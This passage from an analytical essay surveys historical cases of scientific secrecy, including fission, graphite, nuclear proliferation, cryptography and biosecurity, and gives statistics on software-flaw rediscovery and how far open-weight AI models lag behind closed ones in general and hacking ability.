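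Joliot refused. His group believed in open science and could hardly imagine everyone honouring a pact promoted, as far as it knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. It also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. Even if the pact held, the French expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An erroneous news release had also convinced them that Americans had already published the main result. Smyth gives a simpler explanation in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account. He writes that Joliot apparently refused because one letter had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined.

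On 22 April *Nature* published the Paris group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries.

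This is close to a textbook case of the unilateralist's curse, since the least worried party decided for everyone. Joliot's group also misjudged how soon others would publish. It believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but its only competitor was Columbia, which was willing to wait. It is less clear how much time a pact would have gained. *Nature* had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, and *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, calls it "common knowledge" in 1939 that a bomb had come closer. The pact could have hidden the evidence that a chain reaction would work, but it could not have hidden the idea of trying to produce one.

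### The graphite measurement

Szilard had more success a year later. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American journals carried on almost as before. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation, "Divergent Chain Reaction in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon" (title from the editor's receipt, Tate 1940). It found a strong possibility that a nuclear reactor could be made to work, and Szilard asked the editor not to print it until further notice.

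Such a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, would work only if it absorbed very few. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured graphite's absorption and found that it was extremely small. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, a senior colleague who had given up on secrecy the year before, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied.

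Others published sensitive information without realising it was sensitive. In late May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that predicted the element later named plutonium and its value as a nuclear fuel. Within weeks the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. They had not connected their work with fission, so a pact among people who understood the danger could not have stopped them.

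Their letter brought protests from as far away as Britain. It also helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already writing to journal editors to propose that authors send papers on fission to his committee. The committee would approve the harmless ones for publication and circulate the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, which addressed the French concern about credit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish the withheld papers.

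The graphite measurement may have been the most valuable of these secrets. Later in 1940, German scientists concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

More recent work disputes the usual story of a German blunder. The story concerns Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen's measurement of neutron absorption in the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity. They expressed absorption in millibarns, a unit of area that represents the chance of a nucleus capturing a neutron. They found 9.2 for the graphite, or 7.5 for carbon alone after subtracting what they thought the impurities absorbed. Werner Heisenberg had predicted about 3 for carbon, and the modern value is 3.2.

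Park, Herzele and Koeth recalculated the experiment with modern data in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They put the absorption of the Siemens graphite at about 7.7 millibarns, so the material really was poor. It contained boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. Its impurities were equivalent to 6.6 parts of boron per million, against 1.4 to 3.4 for the American graphites that Fermi's group considered. American manufacturers had access to unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite. Siemens had also used American coke, but the imports stopped in January 1940. Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was right about the graphite Germany could get, and that choosing heavy water was a rational response to the available materials and wartime priorities.

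This weakens the claim for secrecy but does not refute it. Bothe thought carbon itself was the problem, partly because a colleague's tests of graphite had detected no boron. A published American figure would have given him a reason to suspect his sample and ask for a better one, but he would then have had to find it during the war, without imports. Ord (2022) lists understanding graphite and acquiring it as separate prerequisites for an atomic bomb, and the American physicists could withhold only the understanding.

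German scientists also had most of what they needed to correct the error themselves. Several months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in the Siemens graphite, but Bothe apparently never learned of it directly. Park and colleagues calculate that Hanle's result, combined with a better value for how carbon scatters neutrons, would have given Bothe 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, close to the 4.9 the Americans used. Poor communication inside the German project may therefore have mattered as much as American secrecy.

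The silence also misled people on the Allied side and, for part of the time it lasted, delayed them as well as the enemy. Joliot's collaborators, who fled to England in 1940, were committed to heavy water, and British scientists followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. The secret was kept from the public for about five years, until the American government described its wartime reactors in 1945.

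### What the silence gave away

In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium can split spontaneously, without a neutron striking it. The bookseller and science blogger Ptak writes that the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, yet became "publicly invisible". When Flyorov looked for responses in 1942, he found that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

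People outside physics could see the gap in published research. During the war, TIME reported that the *Physical Review* was appearing once a month instead of twice because there was so little new research that was not secret. In the same item, it reported that American scientific publications had adopted voluntary censorship.

Soviet leaders learned far more from the use of the bomb than from the missing papers. From Flyorov's inference, they knew that a rival took the bomb seriously, but not how to build one or whether it would work. A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, written with Graham Spinardi, describes the Soviet programme as a modest research effort until 1945, when the explosions in New Mexico and Japan showed that the task was not impossibly hard. Stalin then gave it top priority.

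To hide its secrecy, a group would have to withhold its most sensitive results while publishing enough other work to look normal. Breit's committee approved some papers, but too few to keep the journal at its old size. Likewise, if an AI laboratory suddenly stops publishing on a subject, its competitors can infer, as Flyorov did, that the work is continuing in secret.

### Bombs from open sources

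By the 1960s American officials worried less about a single nuclear rival than about nuclear weapons spreading to many countries. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The following year the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a small country could design a bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records.

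The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently completed doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because its members knew the answers and might have revealed them by how they reacted in person.

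The laboratory had expected the experiment to take a year, but it took three, with about three person-years of work. It ended in the spring of 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of a design for a plutonium bomb. After their last Livermore briefing, a weapons designer told Dobson and Selden that the device would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Nobody built it, so the evidence that the design would have worked is expert judgement.

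Unlike the wartime designers, Dobson and Selden knew that a bomb was possible, and no censor could have hidden this from them. They could also use two decades of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. But officials placed them in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates, and the designer who edited their report suggested, when asked, that not just any three physicists could have done the same.

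American law treats a new nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if every fact in it was already public. The government therefore immediately classified a design that physicists had spent three years producing from published works. More than half a century later, officials still black out the titles of those works to withhold how the physicists selected and arranged public facts.

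In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a radical monthly, from publishing an article by Howard Morland containing conjectures about how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy obtained a court order that kept the article from readers for about six months, until the case collapsed and the magazine printed it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi judge that the lawsuit backfired. It drew attention to the article, and because the government had to explain why Morland's inferences mattered, it in effect officially confirmed some that readers might otherwise have doubted. It also made collecting such information a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed technical report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the original weapons laboratory, because officials had declassified it by mistake.

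### Why published designs did not produce many bombs

By the mid-1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi counted only six countries that had exploded a nuclear device and three more that had, or had once had, the capacity to do so. That is fewer than one would expect if three young physicists could design a bomb from library books.

The main obstacle to building a bomb is getting plutonium or enriched uranium, and making either requires an industry. The reactors at Hanford, which produced plutonium for the wartime American project, took up to 45,000 people to build. The estimate in the Nth Country Experiment was that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million in the money of the time, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still regards access to these materials as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Plutonium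 and enriched uranium are rival goods, and inspectors can look for the plants that make them.

The skill of the people doing the work is another obstacle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which is unwritten know-how such as how to ride a bicycle. People can learn explicit knowledge from documents, but they generally acquire tacit knowledge by working beside someone who has it or by trial and error. AI engineers have the same kind of know-how.

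Even the founders of the American project underestimated how much engineering the bomb would require. According to an article in The Independent, Edward Teller recalled a colleague advising him not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

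Countries with a copy of the American design did not build the bomb much faster than the Americans did, according to dates collected by MacKenzie and Spinardi. This suggests that explicit knowledge was not enough.

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Design help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | None |
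| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | A detailed diagram and description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |

The Soviet designers got their diagram from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, and set out to copy the design. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's material had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat the same calculations and experiments.

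Over twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them compiled a manual from memory. Each had seen only part of the work, so they could describe the finished bomb better than they could explain how to make it. In 1944 British planners had expected a staff of fewer than 400 to cover both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on weapons.

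Buying modern equipment doesn't remove the need for skilled people. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had been running its nuclear weapons programme since the mid-1970s without producing a bomb, even though it had searched the open literature thoroughly and bought furnaces, presses and specialised cameras from Western companies. An Israeli air raid destroyed a reactor in 1981, but a shortage of skilled people also held back uranium production and design work.

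The evidence has weaknesses, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several. Each country in the table had to make its own plutonium or uranium, so we can't tell from the dates how long the design alone would have taken. Governments also differed in how urgently they wanted a bomb and how much they would spend. The first tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if foreign designers lacked something essential. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for moving from atomic to hydrogen bombs, which the Soviet Union, Britain and China all did faster than the United States. And some of the nearly fifty people interviewed for the study worked at laboratories that opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to emphasise skills that only testing can maintain.

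MacKenzie and Spinardi also cannot rule out that a group able to buy the material, and wanting only one unreliable bomb, would need much less skill than the well-documented programmes, which all aimed at a modern arsenal. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried this. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, puts enriched uranium or plutonium first in an incomplete list of requirements that also includes money, test sites and institutions able to manage a large construction project. A published design therefore removes only a small part of the difficulty.

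A rival that steals an AI training recipe must still repeat much of the work, much as Khariton had to with a diagram of the bomb. A weights file already contains the result of the training, so it is closer to a finished bomb than to a diagram of one. The chips needed to run it can also be rented, unlike plutonium.

### Two secrets in cryptography

Building a nuclear weapon requires scarce material such as plutonium, but anyone who understands a new method of making or breaking codes can usually use it with an ordinary computer. Secrecy in cryptography therefore depends much more on keeping other people from having the same idea.

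Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that requirement by letting each person publish one key and keep another private. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that this was possible. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ withheld their work from everyone outside a small official circle.

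In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, published the idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. The next year a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method very like Cocks's. Both groups made their discoveries without any leak from GCHQ. The agency did not acknowledge its own work until 1997, so it hid the fact of its discovery for 27 years but had sole possession of the practical methods for only two to four. After that, secrecy protected little except the agency's practice of not discussing its work.

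Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking a cipher by making small changes to its input and studying how the output changes. The National Security Agency and the IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher that the American government adopted in 1977, both knew of the technique by 1974. IBM agreed to keep it secret. It stayed secret until two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered it and published it around 1990. In 1994 one of the IBM designers confirmed that his team had already known about it.

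IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for some 16 years, yet banks and other users of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) were still protected because its designers had built in resistance to the attack. People designing other ciphers received no warning, and some of their products turned out to be vulnerable. The DES designers also refused to explain some of their choices, which led outsiders to suspect that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness. Biham and Shamir's work suggested that those choices had instead strengthened the cipher, at least against this kind of attack, but for years the public could not tell whether the secrecy was protecting them or hiding a weakness.

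One of these secrets may have lasted four times as long as the other because fewer people were searching for it. Public-key methods solved a problem that outsiders could see and wanted to solve, whereas few people outside government were attacking modern ciphers in the 1970s. The difference fits the idea that substitution time depends on how many people are searching, but two cases can't establish it.

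### Redaction and tiered access in biology

Biologists usually publish their results, and arguments about withholding them tend to start when a paper is nearly ready to print. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus could become transmissible between mammals. That December a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

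The board wanted health officials and qualified researchers to receive the full versions, but there was no workable system for deciding who qualified or getting the papers to them. Supporters of publication argued that laboratories monitoring the virus in birds needed the details to recognise dangerous changes. In March 2012 the board examined revised manuscripts and dropped its request for redaction. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The request kept the details from most scientists for about six months, although the existence of the results had already been reported around the world.

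In 2013 scientists in California reported what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They published the discovery but withheld the genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin would work against it. Other laboratories later showed that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence became public. The condition for ending the secrecy was clearer than it was for the H5N1 details, since an effective antitoxin would remove the reason for it. But withholding the sequence made it harder for outsiders to check whether the toxin was new, or as hard to treat as its discoverers thought.

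A paper published in *Science* in October 2025 had a system for getting sensitive details to the people who needed them, which the flu board had lacked. A team led by Microsoft researchers studied how companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. They found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of hazardous proteins that some of the screening software missed. The team told the software's makers and worked with them on improvements before publishing.

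The paper disclosed the weakness but withheld the most sensitive data and code. An independent biosecurity organisation holds these and decides who may have them, with stricter checks for the more dangerous material. Scientists with a good reason can therefore reproduce the work without everything being published. It is too soon to say how well this will last. Every approved applicant is another possible source of a leak, and a capable group that has read the paper knows what to look for and may be able to recreate the missing data with its own tools.

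### Missing cases and missing comparisons

Historians can study these secrets because someone eventually revealed them. If GCHQ had not disclosed its earlier work in 1997, histories of public-key cryptography would begin in 1976. A dangerous discovery that an agency or company never disclosed would not appear in any list of cases. Failed attempts at secrecy leave more evidence, including court files, angry letters and news reports, so this collection probably makes secrecy look less effective than it is. Nobody can say by how much, because the number of undisclosed successes is unknown.

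The participants' memories are also biased. After the war, Heisenberg and his close collaborators increasingly blamed Bothe's measurement for Germany's failure to use graphite. Park and colleagues trace how later writers repeated this story. It was convenient for the people who told it, and it made the American secret look more important, since a single published number would have exposed the supposed mistake.

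Historians also cannot observe what would have happened without the secrecy. To judge what withholding the graphite figure achieved, they would have to know whether Bothe would have believed it, whether Siemens could have found purer coke, and whether the German army would have paid for a reactor. They can still disagree about all three eight decades later, even with access to the captured German reports. The same problem arises where secrecy was abandoned. If nobody has misused the H5N1 papers, the reason might be that publication was safe, that would-be attackers lacked the skill, or that none of them wanted to try.

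More cases of the same kind would help only a little, because for each one we also don't know what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can learn more where there are many similar secrets to compare, such as software flaws that separate people may find independently, or wartime patent applications that the American government kept secret while it allowed comparable ones to proceed.

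## Statistics: how fast secrets leak and rivals catch up

Economists have studied many company plans and wartime inventions to see how well secrecy worked and what its drawbacks were. Security researchers have counted how often separate people find the same software flaw. AI researchers usually compare test scores to see how long followers take to match the leading models.

### Company plans and wartime patents

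The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals learned what they were doing. He reported in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Once it existed, they generally had detailed information about how it worked within about a year.

The information spread when engineers changed jobs or talked to friends at other companies, when suppliers and customers passed it on, and when competitors bought the new product and took it apart. A firm that guarded one of these routes could still lose information through the others.

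Mansfield relied on what firms believed about their rivals, and a firm may not notice an early leak. He also measured when rivals had the information, which could be well before they had a competing product. For example, a chemical company that learns how a rival's process works must still build a plant to use it.

Governments can enforce secrecy more strictly than companies. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications. Each order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or seeking a patent abroad. Orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and officials lifted nearly all the wartime orders together when the war ended.

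*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) compares what happened afterwards in types of technology that received many secrecy orders and in those that received few. The orders appear to have kept sensitive inventions out of public view. But firms that received them moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, some fifteen years after the secrecy ended. The orders also limited commercial use of the inventions and held back later work that would have built on them.

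Firms may have reacted partly to losing the commercial value of a patent, so a company that chooses secrecy itself might behave differently. The effect on other inventors is harder to avoid, whoever chooses the secrecy, because they cannot build on something they have never seen.

### How often two people find the same software flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about and so has had no time to fix. Someone who keeps one secret, whether to attack with it or to prevent attacks, is betting that nobody else will find it.

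*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, examined records of more than 200 zero-day exploits (working methods of attack) that a private group held between 2002 and 2016. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. For a typical stockpile, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. The exploits had an average life of 6.9 years. A constant rate of 5.7% a year would give about 17 years, so the annual figure is only a rough guide to how long a particular secret will last.

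Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found much higher rates in *Taking Stock*. They collected more than 4,300 flaws from the records of the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Between 15% and 20% were reported independently by at least two people within a year. For Android, the rate reached 20% within 90 days.

At these rates, someone holding 1,000 secret flaws would lose either 57 or 150 to 200 of them in a year. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the flaws studied. The private group in the RAND study had kept flaws worth turning into exploits, and some may have been unusually hard to find. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs that many people search at once, often with the same automated tools and hoping for a reward from the vendor.

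The two teams could also detect different rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could not count cases where a second secretive group found one of the flaws in the RAND study and told nobody, so their figure is probably too low. Herr and colleagues could count duplicate reports to a vendor, but the people defenders fear most do not report flaws to vendors. Neither rate measures the chance that a hostile government will find a particular flaw.

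Both sets of data end in 2016, before AI models could find flaws on their own. AI may well raise rediscovery rates, because people who run the same model on the same program are likely to find some of the same flaws. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, which cost roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. The model worked from the patches rather than rediscovering the flaws independently, but the result still makes a low rediscovery rate less reassuring.

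### How to calculate a catch-up lag

A flaw is either secret or not, but one AI model can be nearly as good as another. To measure how far a group of followers is behind, researchers therefore need a test that produces a score. The simplest calculation is:

lag = D − T

D is the date when the follower's model came out, and T is the earliest date when any leading model had at least the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this to the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level earlier, giving a lag of 3.4 months. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag does not measure how much the leader has improved since reaching the follower's level.

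The lag also grows every day until a better open model comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days.

The lag can also look very different when measured back from a new open model than when measured forward from a closed one. By Raschka's measure, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind when it appeared in July 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, finds that the same model was the first open one to match GPT-4, 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The tests are different, but both figures can be right, because the Llama model also matched a model OpenAI had released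 in May 2024.

A company considering whether to withhold a capability needs to know how long others will take to reach it. Nobody can calculate that lag for the newest capabilities, because followers haven't reached them yet. Researchers can calculate lags only for gaps that have already closed.

### General ability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this calculation more carefully. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better.

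To decide whether a gap in scores was significant, the researchers drew new samples from the test results many times and recalculated the scores. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations, they counted it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months by this rule, and six months when they instead required the open model to have the higher score.

Their data on Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, show why the rule matters. K2.6 scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But its uncertainty range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could easily have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro. The lenient rule resolves such uncertainty in the follower's favour, which makes four months a low estimate.

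Over the same period, the average gap in scores was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Someone who reads only "four months behind" may therefore underestimate the difference in ability that Epoch AI measured.

Epoch AI previously estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the 90% confidence interval for the later gap, 7 to 11 points, includes the earlier figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the lead as stable at about six months for several years, though this is a commentator's summary and not a new measurement.

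Extrapolating from a single index can make open models appear to be catching up faster than they are. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe this result. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's estimate, which uses a different index from the company that publishes the Intelligence Index, built for comparing models over time.

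Long trends mislead partly because tests become outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a single set of benchmarks should not be used to measure several years of models, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. On a test designed for 2026 models, those from 2023 all score near the bottom, and small chance differences determine their ranking. On a test from 2023, recent models all score near the top, so the follower appears to have caught up when the test can no longer distinguish it from the leader.

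In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* described the gap as narrowing, after K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with the three to six months that Mozilla had estimated for open models in September. It reported that the United States was closing loopholes that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad, and that American developers were making their models harder to distil.

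One financial test shows little about overall ability, and the nine-month figure is a forecast. The 93-day lag does not refute that forecast, because Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro before tighter chip rules could have had much effect on its training.

The lag also depends on which open models are counted. On 3 December, the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo. Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed leaders, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro. An organisation that refuses to use Chinese models therefore waits almost twice as long as one that will use any open model.

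### Attack skills and other abilities

A safety policy has to consider the abilities that could cause harm, and followers may be further behind on some of these than on others. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares models on two kinds of hacking test.

The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 usually need at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

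The second kind is a simulated attack on a whole network. In one called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leaders in hacking even when it was new. The published range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open model, and V4-Pro was further behind on this attack.

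AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on hacking appears to have narrowed. AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, since its researchers made no special effort to get the best out of them. They also warn that the results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026, or to draw conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

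Other groups have found similar lags on hacking with different tests. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind. Lyptus measured how long a task each model could complete, based on the time a human would need, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models are therefore about one doubling behind, which means they can complete tasks about half as long as the leading models can.

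An attacker may make up some of the difference by spending more. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, progress of that size would take about ten months. Open models might benefit less from a larger budget, but AISI found them much cheaper to run at advertised prices. One long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

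Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on the Cyber ECI, matched the score that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI built the Cyber ECI from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test writing exploits. GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 within a few months.

Anthropic's researchers suggest a slightly shorter time. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in late September that GLM-5.3, an open model, could now build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could do so. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in how people see open ones. Its claim is also about whether a model can build such exploits at all, while Barry compares overall scores, so GLM-5.3 could still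 be worse at it than Mythos Preview.

The few results available seem to justify AISI's warning about other abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes an August 2025 test of practical biological knowledge that could be misused. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models scored within five points of the estimate for human experts.

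There was almost no gap on that test, although open models were months behind on general ability. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A developer cannot safely use the lag on one of these tests to decide how long another ability will stay exclusive.

### The independent tests of Kimi K3

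Kimi K3 shows how much a model's reputation can differ from its results on a dangerous task. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes its July 2026 release as a "shock debut" that rattled Silicon Valley because it approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. This was fair on general ability, as Raschka calculates that the model was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

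In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

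The difference was largest at the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. K3 reached this stage in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. A model can score 32% without reaching it because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash. Partial progress is much less useful to an attacker who wants to take over a computer.

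K3 did better in "The Last Ones", completing 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended business network by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. But the simulation has no human defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

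These results are preliminary. The two institutes could run only some of their tests on K3 because of the way it was hosted, and its overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to test what the models could do, so K3 is compared with abilities that ordinary customers can't fully use.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven performance. A developer that trains a model on a closed model's answers can only copy abilities that the answers contain, and closed models with safeguards often refuse to write exploits. Moonshot AI may also have put less effort into hacking than into ordinary programming. The test results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

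Whatever the cause, the weakness in open models did not last long. According to Anthropic's researchers, by the end of September GLM-5.3 could produce the complete exploits that K3 had failed to produce in July. The working Firefox exploits that Lee described in October also suggest that open models had overcome this weakness. The tests were not identical, so they do not show exactly when this happened. A developer that had looked only at K3 in July could easily have concluded that open models would need much longer.

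### How a capability spreads when nothing leaks

Even perfect security would not keep a capability exclusive forever, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. They improve the architecture, choose better data or waste less computation during training. As training takes less computing power, more organisations can afford to build models as capable as those that only the richest could build before.

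Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, estimates a factor of 16 to 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). His estimate applies only to catching up to a level that some model has already reached.

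If f is the yearly factor, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost this much after t years, assuming that chips stay the same price:

cost = $100 million / f^t

| Yearly factor | After 4 months | After 1 year | Time until the cost is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | $100 million | $100 million | Never |
| 6 (Epoch AI's central estimate) | $55 million | $16.7 million | 2.6 years |
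| 16 (bottom of Scher's range) | $40 million | $6.3 million | 1.7 years |
| 50 (top of Epoch AI's range) | $27 million | $2 million | 1.2 years |
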